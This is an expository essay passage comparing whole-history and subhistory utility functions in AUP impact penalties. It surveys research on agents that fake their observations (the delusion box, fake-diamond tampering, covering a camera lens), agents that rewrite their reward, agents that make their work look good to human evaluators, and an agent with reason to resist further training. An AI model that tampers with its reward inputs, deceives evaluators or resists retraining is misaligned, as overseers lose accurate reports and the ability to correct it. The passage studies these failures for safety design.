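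The same principle appears in the theory of how agents should choose their actions. The University of Toronto's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* explain that an agent can choose based on the current state alone if it observes that state fully and the state determines the probabilities of what follows. If it observes only part of the state, its choices need to depend on the history of its observations. AUP follows this rule when it predicts and plans, because the model receives g. Filan's argument extends the rule to scoring outcomes.

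Another commenter made the same case to Turner and proposed a correction to the formula. The commenter wrote that utility is "really" a function of the state of the universe, and that all the agent's observations are evidence about that state, including those from before the period being scored. In the commenter's example, an early action indicated that all later observations would be fake. The commenter thought the utility of the later period should reflect that, and so suggested applying u to everything from step 1.

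Turner replied that scoring only the later stretch was deliberate. Attainable utility was meant to be about "building favorable strings of observations", and Turner was fine with this being shallow. Turner added that AUP does catch the fake case for utility functions that "care", but didn't explain how. It might do so through functions that demand a check, or because an agent that gains control of its own screen can suddenly produce whatever images a function rewards. The Go function's attainable value would then rise from 0.4 to 1, adding 0.6 to the penalty. The second explanation doesn't help with Filan's swap, though, because replacing Rohin gives the agent no control over the screen beyond what it gets from having an easier opponent.

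Whether Turner's answer is good enough depends on what the auxiliary goals are for. If they only need to detect an agent that is gaining power, goals defined over strings of observations may work well, since power over the world usually brings power over what one observes. An agent that swaps Rohin for an equally strong program has neither gained nor lost power. But Turner also hoped that AUP would leave the agent able to achieve the true human goal. People's goals are mostly about the world, and they would want to beat Rohin, or have real neighbours, rather than see screens and faces that look right. An agent can preserve its ability to produce every pattern of later observations and still make such a goal impossible.

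### A swap the agent didn't see

The whole history can also lack relevant evidence. Suppose somebody else replaces Rohin with the program before the agent connects and leaves no sign of the swap. The agent's whole history is then the same as in an ordinary game. If the agent has no reason to suspect a swap, the whole-history value is 0.4, although the agent's actual chance of beating Rohin is 0.

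The formula gives the right answer for the evidence the agent has. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody made the swap, and the moves provide no evidence either way, a win is worth 0.9 and the attainable value is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. But U depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so it must give the same score to two worlds in which those are identical, even when V would score them differently.

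The two definitions also give different values when evidence arrives later. Suppose that at move 20, the agent receives a message from Rohin saying that the connection failed at move 3 and that someone else must have been playing since. If the agent believes the message, the whole-history value falls to nearly 0 and stays there. A subhistory that starts at move 21 doesn't contain the message, so the function again assigns full value to a win. Here the agent has done nothing wrong, and the missing evidence is an observation rather than an action.

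An impact measure mainly has to assess the agent's own actions. These are always in the agent's history, but the agent may not know what they do. Suppose it presses a button marked "improve connection" and this replaces Rohin. Its history contains the button press but nothing to show what the button did. A whole-history penalty would be 0 for this goal unless the model assigned some probability to the replacement. If that probability were 10%, the attainable value would fall from 0.4 to 0.36, adding 0.04 to the penalty.

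## Reward functions that read the whole history or the agent's beliefs

The parcel robot's score depends only on its last camera image, so it could leave the parcel in the hall and tape a photograph of the parcel on the study desk over its lens. Swapping Rohin for a program was odd behavior for a Go-playing agent, but covering the lens may be the robot's easiest way to a perfect score. Researchers were studying agents that feed false inputs to their own reward or utility functions years before the dispute over AUP, and they reached an answer similar to Filan's.

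### The delusion box

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise a reward signal that reaches it along with its observations. An agent that gains control of the signal can set it to the maximum. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, which applies a utility function to its history instead of receiving a reward signal.

This doesn't help if the function depends only on the observations. Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a *delusion box* between the world and its sensors. Each action has two parts. One affects the world in the usual way, and the other is a small program that converts what the world sends into what the agent observes. The program passes everything through unchanged at first, but the agent can rewrite it to produce any observation.

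An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box delivers a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P > 1/(2 − r̄), so with r̄ = 0.5 the agent uses the box by the time P passes ⅔.

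A goal-seeking agent, whose utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal, also uses the box. If real success takes five steps, a 1/16 chance that the box can display success in one step is enough for the agent to use it. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau examined, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because the box would cut it off from the part of the world it has most to learn about.

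The program for the box is part of the agent's action, so the agent's history contains a complete record of the deception. But the goal-seeker's utility function takes only the observations as input. As with the swap in the Go game, the score can't reflect the action that made the observations misleading.

### Scoring a model of the world

People can care about things they aren't currently observing. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave the example of an owner who can't see or hear their dogs, and so concludes that the dogs are resting in the kitchen. The owner wants the dogs to be happy, and uses a mental model of the house to judge whether they are. Watching a film on television changes what the owner sees and hears, but not what the owner believes about the dogs.

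Hibbard proposed that an artificial agent learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and compute utility from that model. The utility function scores events in the model, including ones the agent can't observe. The utility of a whole history is the expected score given that history. This is the same conditional expectation as in the Go game, with the learned model supplying the probabilities.

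In Hibbard's first example, the world consists of three switches. The agent can observe the first and third, and it scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the second. It also has a delusion box that can make the two visible switches appear in any position. The second switch always copies the position the first had one step earlier, so an agent that sees the first switch's true position can guess correctly every time. The first switch follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the agent used the box at the previous step, it has to predict where the first switch was, and its expected score falls from 1 to 0.99. If it keeps using the box, its accuracy gradually falls toward chance.

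The agent therefore leaves the box alone. False readings would make the hidden switch harder to guess, and they can't raise the agent's score, because that depends on the switch itself. Hibbard stressed that this works only if the utility function takes in the agent's actions as well as its observations. Without the actions, the calculation couldn't account for the agent having blinded itself.

The argument has limits. If the first switch always followed its rule, an agent that had learned the rule would no longer need to look, so it would have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it. Hibbard showed the result only for particular examples. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and a description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in the finished model.

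Everitt and Hutter described a related difficulty in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An agent that scores the state of a chessboard tries to win, whereas one that scores its sensor readings may prefer to make the sensors show a win. But the first agent's utility function has to use the agent's internal representation of the board. If that representation is spread across a neural network, the designers may not know which parts of it stand for a won game. Even if they do, the agent's model may be wrong, and Hibbard acknowledged in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model become errors in the utility function.

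### Fake diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out more generally when an agent has a reason to tamper like this. They distinguish changing the reward function itself, for instance by editing its source code, from changing the information the function receives. The photograph over the lens is an example of the second, which they call *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function).

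In their model of it, the world at time t is in a state Sₜ that neither the agent nor the reward function can observe directly. Both receive an observation

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Θₜ describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in Θₜ is harmless. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows about the desk, and the designer expects this. Tampering means pushing the relationship outside the range the designer intended.

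Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid containing rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent can push objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area. It can see only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view on each visit, and another adds a fake rock. The researchers compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes.

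The intended solution is to take one step up, push the diamond to the right into the goal area, and stop. But the agent gets more reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles seem to contain diamonds, then going to look at the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie in the goal area, the reward function counts four diamonds, although the grid contains only one.

The agent can change its reward without moving a real diamond, because its action changes Θ, which changes the observation, which changes the reward. The agent does have one reason to keep its view clear, since it uses the same observations to navigate. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, because the agent could then cover that camera's lens and keep its own clean.

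Rewarding the latest observation is the extreme case of scoring a subhistory, since it leaves out all actions and earlier observations. A longer subhistory helps somewhat, because if the agent walks about during the scored period, the fake diamonds move with it, which could count as a sign of tampering. But suppose the agent tapes on a single fake diamond, walks to a spot where the picture covers an empty goal tile, and stands still. If scoring begins then, its actions and observations can be the same as those of an agent that pushed the real diamond onto the tile. As in the Go game, only their whole histories differ, because one includes a visit to the fake-diamond tile.

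### A reward for following the instructions

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *history-based* rewards, which can depend on every action and observation so far. They claim (Claim 7) that such a reward can avoid the tampering problem whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history.

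The proof uses an argument they credit to earlier work by Leike and colleagues (2018). Let π be a deterministic policy that does the task. At each step, compare the agent's actions so far with the ones π would have chosen:

Rₜ = 1 if Aᵢ = π(O₁, A₁, …, Oᵢ) for every i up to t, and Rₜ = 0 otherwise

The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it first departs from π, and 0 from then on. It does best by following π, and so it does the task. In the grid, the agent keeps receiving 1 only if it moves one step up, then moves right, then stops. If it visits the fake-diamond tile, it receives 0 from then on, however many diamonds the camera shows.

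The whole history matters here because the reward has to stay at 0 after a departure. A function that read only the history starting ten steps after the departure would have no record of it and could start rewarding the agent again.

Everitt and colleagues warn that this reward isn't much use in practice, because a designer who could write down π would usually find it easier to program the agent with π directly. The reward already contains the agent's instructions, whereas designers use rewards because they can often recognise a finished job without knowing the best way to do it. They want a function that detects whether the diamond is in the goal area and lets the agent find its own route. Claim 7 doesn't provide such a function, but it does show that using the whole history is no obstacle if the task can be done reliably at all.

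That condition isn't trivial either. If the world is unpredictable or unfamiliar, a reliable policy generally needs observations that contain some information about the task. An agent whose camera was covered from the start might have no reliable way to find the diamond, in which case the claim wouldn't apply.

A history-based reward function also can't prevent its own replacement, because once the agent has installed a new one, the old one can no longer penalise it for doing so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a reward-maximising agent will take an action called REWIRE that fixes every future reward at a high value. The proof also holds if the agent chooses its actions from its full history instead of from a belief about the present, so giving the agent its whole history doesn't stop it from tampering. In Claim 7, by contrast,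 the reward function receives the history, but this helps only while that function remains in force. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based rewards with other designs, such as an agent that uses its present reward function to evaluate all its plans, including plans to change that function.

### Rewards based on what the agent believes

Histories are long, and most of their contents are irrelevant to whether the diamond is in the goal area. Agents that plan with a predictive model often keep a *belief state*, a summary of the history that the model uses instead. It may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal by giving this summary to the reward function. Observations then affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. After visiting the fake-diamond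 tile, the agent knows that the new diamond is a picture, so its belief about the real diamond doesn't change and neither does the reward.

If an agent computes its belief state B from its history, then any reward R(B) is also a function of the history, so a history-based reward can capture every task that a belief-based reward can. The reverse doesn't hold, because the belief state may leave out information that the reward depends on. For example, a model trained to predict future observations can do so without tracking how many jumping jacks the agent has done, if that number will never affect what the agent observes.

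In the grid, it does make sense for the belief state to include the real diamond's position, because that position can affect what the agent sees later. The agent's view is clear at first, and all the fakes disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth. For the Go game, a belief state that included the probability that Rohin was still playing would be enough.

It also matters whose beliefs determine the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses systems trained on human judgements when the human sees only part of what happens. If the training method is based on the false assumption that the human sees everything, it favours behaviour that looks good to the human. Whenever the resulting behaviour is not optimal, the system is making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, or both. The problem would disappear if the human knew the system's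 complete policy and how the world worked, and drew the right conclusions from the available observations. Real evaluators rarely know that much, whereas an agent at least has a record of its own actions.

### When the model changes

Belief-based rewards have the added problem that they can depend on how the agent's model stores its beliefs. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and the agent is 90% sure it is in the first. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number in the pair, switching models changes it from 0.9 to 0.1, even though neither the world nor the agent's opinion of it has changed. The agent would then start working towards the opposite result. This can happen without any tampering, since ordinary training can change how a model stores its beliefs.

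How the agent responds depends on how it plans. One type of agent considers that its future self may use a different model and so pursue different ends. By Claim 8, such an agent may have a reason to keep its present model, which could mean resisting further training. It could also accept the new model if the reward function changed to match it.

Another type of agent plans as if its present model were going to choose all its later actions. According to Claim 9, this agent has no reason to influence its future model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It may still change its plans when somebody updates the model, but it won't try to prevent or arrange the update.

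The solution to tampering in Claim 9 works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can look for beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success. A function that scores raw histories has a simpler input format, because a camera image or motor command looks the same after the model has been retrained. But it has to infer what the images and commands imply about the world. Everitt and colleagues left it to future experiments to determine which kind is easier to design or train, and thought the best reward functions might use both histories and beliefs.

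### Experiments with deceptive observations

Recent experiments have come close to testing these ideas. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained agents in several small worlds where they could earn reward without doing the task. In one, the agent has to water tomatoes that dry out at random, but it can also step into a bucket that works much like a delusion box, making everything look like a watered tomato.

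When a reward differs from what their agent expected, the agent checks the new experience before learning from it. It simulates some further training with the experience and some without, then scores the resulting behaviour in each case using its current estimate of value. If including the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it. Over ten runs in each world, agents trained this way ended up performing about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults.

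However, the agents first trained in a version of the tomato world without the bucket, and the researchers gave them a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect to use in scoring. The learned reward depends on the current state and action, not on the whole history. So the experiment shows that an agent with a good idea of its task and a model that the bucket doesn't affect can refuse to learn from deceptive rewards, but not that an agent could work out from its own history which observations to distrust.

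Limiting the reward is no substitute for this. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents tampered in all 80 runs where tampering was possible, even though their rewards stopped growing once a need was satisfied. In the first two of the four settings, they solved the task in 1 of 40 runs with tampering available and in all 40 runs without it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI system that cares for a person, and it follows Everitt and colleagues more closely. The model scores the person's actual condition, and its test cases include a falsified report and a hidden observation. But the paper notes that if the system receives language or other raw input, someone must first work out how to recover the person's needs from it.

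### Rewards the agent can't perceive

Sometimes even a complete and accurate history contains no evidence about whether the agent has succeeded. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) opens with the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. As with the Go game, one can replace the true reward with its expected value given Alice's history.

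Kosoy's first formal example shows how little this can achieve. An agent has two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does. If it starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, it always will. The whole-history reward, which is the expected reward given the agent's history, is therefore ½ at every step for every policy. That is correct on the evidence, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. An agent that knew the right action could earn 1 at every step after the first.

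Later work has studied the less extreme case in which agents see their rewards only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, gives a formal model of this case. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that the common strategy of exploring optimistically can fail in this setting.

Kosoy's remedy is to let the reward depend only on differences in the world that could affect what the agent observes. For every such reward, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average, though running it may reduce the reward. In one illustration, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent look inside but also sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but must otherwise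 leave it closed. A reward for *seeing* paperclips would encourage it to open the shutter at the wrong times.

Kosoy also allows a broader class of rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as on the present state of the world. An agent can estimate these by experiment too, but only if it remembers the entire history. If it forgets part of it, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. For any policy, this class includes a reward that makes that policy the best one, much like the reward in the proof of Claim 7. Access to the whole history therefore makes a faithful reward possible, but it also allows rewards for any other behaviour, so the designer still has to find the right reward.

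## When the past can be left out

Whole histories are hard to score because there are so many of them. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has about a trillion histories after twenty steps, and each further step multiplies the number by four. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, gave this growth as a reason to doubt that agents could learn general history-based rewards. A function that scores only what happens from now on is easier to write down and to learn, and for many goals it leads the agent to the same decisions.

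### Choosing from one past

When an agent decides what to do next, its options differ only in their continuations, because it can't change what it has already done. A subhistory utility u therefore loses nothing if, for every past g and continuation h,

U(gh) = A(g) + B(g) · u(h), with B(g) > 0

Here A(g) is the credit that the goal gives for the past, and B(g) is the weight it gives to whatever follows that past. If the agent follows a plan π from now on, its expected whole-history utility is

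E[U(gh) | g, π] = A(g) + B(g) · E[u(h) | g, π]

The term A(g) adds the same amount to every plan, and B(g) multiplies every plan's score by the same positive number. The plan with the highest expected u therefore also has the highest expected U. The agent still needs g to make predictions, so the expectations on both sides are conditional on g.

The function u must rank gambles between continuations as U does, as well as the continuations themselves. Suppose that after some past, three continuations are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under U, but 0, 0.9 and 1 under u. Both functions put them in the same order. But an agent offered either the middle continuation for certain or a 60% chance of the best one (and otherwise the worst) should gamble under U and play safe under u. To agree on every such gamble, the two functions have to satisfy the equation above. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's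 theorem that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses this theorem as its starting point.

The equation must also hold when the agent starts and its past is empty. A and B are then fixed numbers, so u is just U on a different scale. A subhistory utility that works after every past must therefore be the original function, apart from scale, applied to h as if the agent had just been switched on. Turner scores subhistories this way, and the method gives the right decisions for exactly the goals that satisfy the equation.

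If B(g) is 0, leaving out the past is harmless too, because every continuation is then equally good. In the Go game, B is 1 and a win is worth having if the agent hasn't replaced Rohin, but after the swap both A and B are 0. An agent that keeps trying to beat the program wastes its effort but does no harm, because its goal is already out of reach. Filan's example is an objection to using u to measure what the swap did, but not to using u for later decisions about the game.

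### Sums of rewards and "exactly once"

The most common goals in reinforcement learning satisfy the equation. A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's current step, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Designers often multiply each successive reward by a further *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. We can split such a sum after k steps:

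r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ = (r₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ) + γᵏ · (rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rₙ)

The first bracket is A(g), the factor γᵏ is B(g), and the last bracket is u(h). For example, suppose the rewards are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 4, γ is 0.9, and the history is split after the third reward. Then A is 2.81, B is 0.729 and u(h) is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so the total is 2.81 + 0.729 × 6.6, or about 7.62. Whatever the agent earned in the first three steps, it should try to make u(h) as large as possible.

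Shah's goal of doing X exactly once doesn't satisfy the equation. The table gives the whole-history utility for each combination of past and continuation.

| X's in the past | No X to come | One X to come | Two X's to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the past contains no X, one X in the future is better than none, but if the past already contains one X, it is better to have none in the future than another one. Multiplying u by a positive B cannot reverse its ranking of futures, so no single u can guide the agent correctly after both pasts.

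Not every goal about the agent's own deeds has this problem. If the goal is to do X *at least* once, the first X fixes the utility at 1 and B drops to 0. A subhistory agent may then do X again, but this doesn't harm the goal. "Never do X" works the same way, except that the first X fixes the utility at 0. An agent can therefore ignore the past when it chooses, even if its goal refers to the past, as long as different pasts don't make different continuations best.

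### Comparing two pasts

AUP's penalty, by contrast, compares prospects that follow two different pasts. Let g₁ be the past that includes the action, g₀ the past that includes the null action, and V(g) the best expected u the agent can reach after g. The penalty terms under the two definitions are:

- whole-history: | A(g₀) + B(g₀)V(g₀) − A(g₁) − B(g₁)V(g₁) |
- subhistory: | V(g₀) − V(g₁) |

The A's now cancel only if they are equal, and the B's can't be ignored. A goal can satisfy the equation, so that the agent never needs its past to make a decision, and still produce two different penalties.

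Suppose ten coins lie on a pavement, and a robot's auxiliary goal is to collect as many as possible over its lifetime, with each coin worth 0.1. In the first minute, three coins roll into a drain. If the robot waits, it has collected none and can still collect seven. If it acts, it drops three of the other coins into its sealed box and can still collect four more. A(g) is 0.1 for each coin in the box, and B(g) is always 1.

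Under the whole-history definition, acting is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0 + 0.7 = 0.7, so the penalty is 0. The subhistory definition drops the first term of each sum, so acting is worth 0.4, waiting is worth 0.7, and the penalty is 0.3.

| What the robot does | In the box | Still reachable | Whole-history penalty | Subhistory penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
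| Collects three coins that were lying still | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Kicks three of those coins into the drain | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Catches the three rolling coins | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Someone who wants the robot to collect coins will prefer the whole-history column. If the robot collects three coins, it can still reach a total of seven, but if it kicks three into the drain, it can reach only four. The subhistory penalty is the same in both cases, so it penalizes progress towards the goal as much as destroying what the goal needs. The whole-history definition also fits the ordinary meaning of being able to achieve a goal, which was Filan's concern.

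The subhistory column fits Turner's contrast between the money a person has and the money they could still get. A robot with three coins in its box and four within reach can gain only four more. Anyone else who wants coins will also find four on the pavement instead of seven, wherever the other three went. If the robot collected all seven at once, the whole-history penalty would still be 0, while the subhistory penalty would be 0.7. Turner wanted to discourage agents from using up the world's resources on a single goal, so a measure that gives 0 for taking every coin is a poor fit. For an auxiliary goal that serves only to measure what can still be gained, 0.3 is the better penalty for taking three coins.

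The coin example changes A, which reflects what the agent has already gained, while the Go example changes B, which reflects whether a later win would still count. The swap leaves A at 0 but reduces B from 1 to 0, whereas the subhistory penalty treats B as 1 in both cases. Turner intended to leave out what the agent has already gained, so Turner's contrast can't justify ignoring the change in B.

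Even goals with ordinary discounting can give odd penalties under the whole-history definition. If γ = 0.9, B(g) after fifty steps is about 0.005, so an action that halves the robot's future earnings at step 51 would receive about half a per cent of the penalty it would receive at the start. The subhistory definition restarts the discounting at each evaluation, so the same loss receives the same penalty whenever it occurs. A designer using whole-history utilities could get this effect by dividing the penalty by B(g), where g is the past that both futures share.

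The two definitions agree most closely when scoring begins where the futures diverge. Both futures then share everything earlier, so the A's cancel and a single B affects only the scale. In the coin example, if scoring starts with the robot's first action, it includes the three coins the robot collects, so the subhistory penalty is also 0. AUP's main penalty starts later, at the end of the plan. If collecting the coins is the first step of a longer plan, the coins are in the box before scoring begins, and the penalty is 0.3. Turner's additional calculation from the action itself gives 0, so the penalty remains 0.3, the larger of the two.

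### What choices don't reveal

We could not learn A or B by observing the robot after it has collected the coins, or after it has waited, because in both cases it picks up what is left. Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that an agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state. To compare prospects from different states, theorists imagine an earlier, hypothetical state in which the agent chooses where to be placed.

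Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two types of preference. A *conditional preference* ranks plans after one given history. A *grand preference* also ranks combinations of history and plan, so it can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. The grand preference determines all the conditional ones, but not the reverse, because there is no automatic way to combine conditional preferences into a grand one.

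Conditional preferences are enough for an agent to choose its actions, but an impact measure needs some version of the grand preference because it subtracts the value after one history from the value after another. Scoring subhistories provides such a preference by assuming that A = 0 and B = 1 after every past. That convention suits Turner's alien, who arrives with no earlier history to score, but the agent's behaviour after the two pasts can't show whether the convention is right.

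### Adding a memory

An agent can save work by carrying forward the few facts about its history that matter instead of scoring the whole history. For example, a diagram of a half-finished chess game doesn't show whether the king has moved, and a king that has moved may not castle. The standard notation for chess positions therefore includes a few letters that show which castling moves are still available. With those letters, a player doesn't need to know how the king and rooks got where they are.

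For "exactly once", the agent needs a counter with three values.

| Counter now | After an X | After any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet | Once | Not yet |
| Once | More than once | Once |
| More than once | More than once | More than once |

A *Markov state* is a summary of the present that makes the past irrelevant to predicting what follows. A description of the agent's surroundings can be a Markov state without including the number of X's, if that number doesn't affect later events. Once we add the counter to the state, the goal becomes "the counter reads *once* at the end", which depends only on the final state, like the parcel robot's goal. "Five jumping jacks in all" needs a counter with seven values, from none to more than five, and the Go game needs only a record of whether the agent has made the swap.

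Computer scientists call a device of this kind a *reward machine*. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it as having a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for giving rewards. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes reward machines as a compact way to represent a class of rewards that can depend on the entire history. For "exactly once", the machine can give a reward of 1 when the counter moves from "not yet" to "once", −1 when it moves from "once" to "more than once", and 0 in all other cases. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 1 if the agent does X exactly once and to 0 otherwise.

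The machine needs accurate reports of the relevant events. If it gets no report that the agent has replaced Rohin, its memory is wrong from then on. A finite memory also isn't enough for every goal. To check that an agent has made as many left turns as right turns, a machine has to store the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit if the history does.

Memory fixes the agent's choices, but a designer who uses the repaired goal in a penalty still has to decide how to score it. Scoring the final reading of the counter and adding up the rewards still to come lead an agent to exactly the same actions. Their attainable values are different:

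| Counter now | Final reading is "once" | Rewards still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 1 | 1 |
| Once | 1 | 0 |
| More than once | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is based on the final reading, it is zero for the first X and as large as possible for the second. If it is based on the rewards still to come, the two penalties are reversed. The difference is again A, the reward of 1 that the agent has already received. A designer who wants to know whether the original goal is still achievable should therefore base the penalty on the final reading.

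Haskell's theory gives the smallest memory sufficient for a goal. It merges two histories if the physical state is the same after both, if the decision maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan, and if they remain equivalent after any shared next step. For "exactly once", this rule yields the three values of the counter. For the coins, it keeps the number of coins in the box, because a history with three coins collected is better than one with none when the rest is the same. The robot needs that number only to compare histories, not to decide which coin to pick up next.

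Some goals about the world require a memory too. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) imagined two worlds, the second with happier people. It may be better to start in the second world than in the first, yet terrible to get from the first to the second by killing and replacing everyone. A utility function that depends only on the final world can't express this. Another commenter replied that utility could depend on the entire history of the world's states. But a record of who lived there at the start and what became of them would often be enough.

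### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

Much of reinforcement learning rests on computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising an expected sum of rewards. This is easy to do if rewards may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can take any utility function U and define the reward for a step t after a history g as the resulting change in utility, U(gt) − U(g). The rewards then add up to U, apart from a constant. But computing them can require a complete memory of the history, so the interesting question is which goals Markov rewards can express.

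Armstrong had studied the easier version in 2018, in which rewards may depend on the past. *Utility versus Reward function* shows how to turn any utility function into a reward function for an agent that knows how many steps it will take. The reward for each step is how much that step changes the expected utility, assuming that the agent follows a chosen reference policy afterwards. On any given history, the expected future reward and the expected utility differ by an amount that depends on the history and the reference policy but not on what the agent does next, so both lead to the same choices. That amount plays the role of A(g), so Armstrong's equivalence doesn't carry over to a penalty that compares two histories.

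The conversion can fail when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent chooses action *a* forever and 0 if it ever chooses *b*, and the reference policy always chooses *b*. The expected utility under that policy is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0, even for an agent that always chooses *a* and therefore has a utility of 1.

Abel and colleagues showed that Markov rewards can't express every task, even in very small worlds. One of their worlds has two states, and the agent should choose a different action in each. It doesn't matter which action it chooses in which state. Suppose the actions don't affect which state comes next. If the agent took action 1 in the first state, action 2 must earn more reward than action 1 in the second. If it took action 2 in the first state, action 1 must earn more in the second. The agent needs to remember what it did in the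 first state, but a Markov reward doesn't take that into account, so it can't meet both requirements.

Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Any of the four directions will do, but the best next move depends on the moves before it. It is enough for the agent to remember its first direction. If a utility function scored only later subhistories, an agent could change direction at every evaluation and still appear to have always moved the same way.

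These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, usually in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the policies in a set had less in common. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a known finite world, or reports that none exists. Some failures would remain even if the utility depended on the whole history. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they produce the same histories, so neither a Markov reward nor a whole-history utility can favour one over the other.

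Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition for goals that one can state as preferences over gambles on finite histories. Four of their axioms are the usual ones for expected utility: the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences contain no cycles, mixing both gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better, and small enough changes in probability don't cause jumps. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the histories are. A preference satisfies all five if and only if some utility function represents it and obeys

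u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. Applying this rule to each step of a past g in turn gives the separability condition again. A(g) is the discounted sum of the rewards in g, and B(g) is the product of its discount factors. Because the factor may vary from step to step, the theorem also covers "at least once", with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0 for X, and a reward of 0 and a factor of 1 for everything else.

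"Exactly once" violates the fifth axiom. A history with one X is better than a history with none, but putting an X in front of both reverses the order, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. Aversion to risk can cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward.

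Pitis found that the past can matter even when each goal on its own satisfies the equation. Suppose an agent values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever, which is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working forever and 1.00 for playing forever. The agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But if tomorrow it evaluates its options as if it had just started, it will again prefer to play for one day and then work, and so it will play forever.

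The sum of the two goals fails the separability condition because their discounts shrink at different rates. After one day of play,

U(gh) = 0.5 + 0.5 · P(h) + 0.9 · W(h)

where P and W are the values of the continuation for play and for work. No single B can replace both 0.5 and 0.9. With the correct weights, starting work on the second day is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 from then on, and another day of play first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. The agent therefore goes to work. It doesn't need its whole history for this, only one remembered weight for each goal, which it updates every day.

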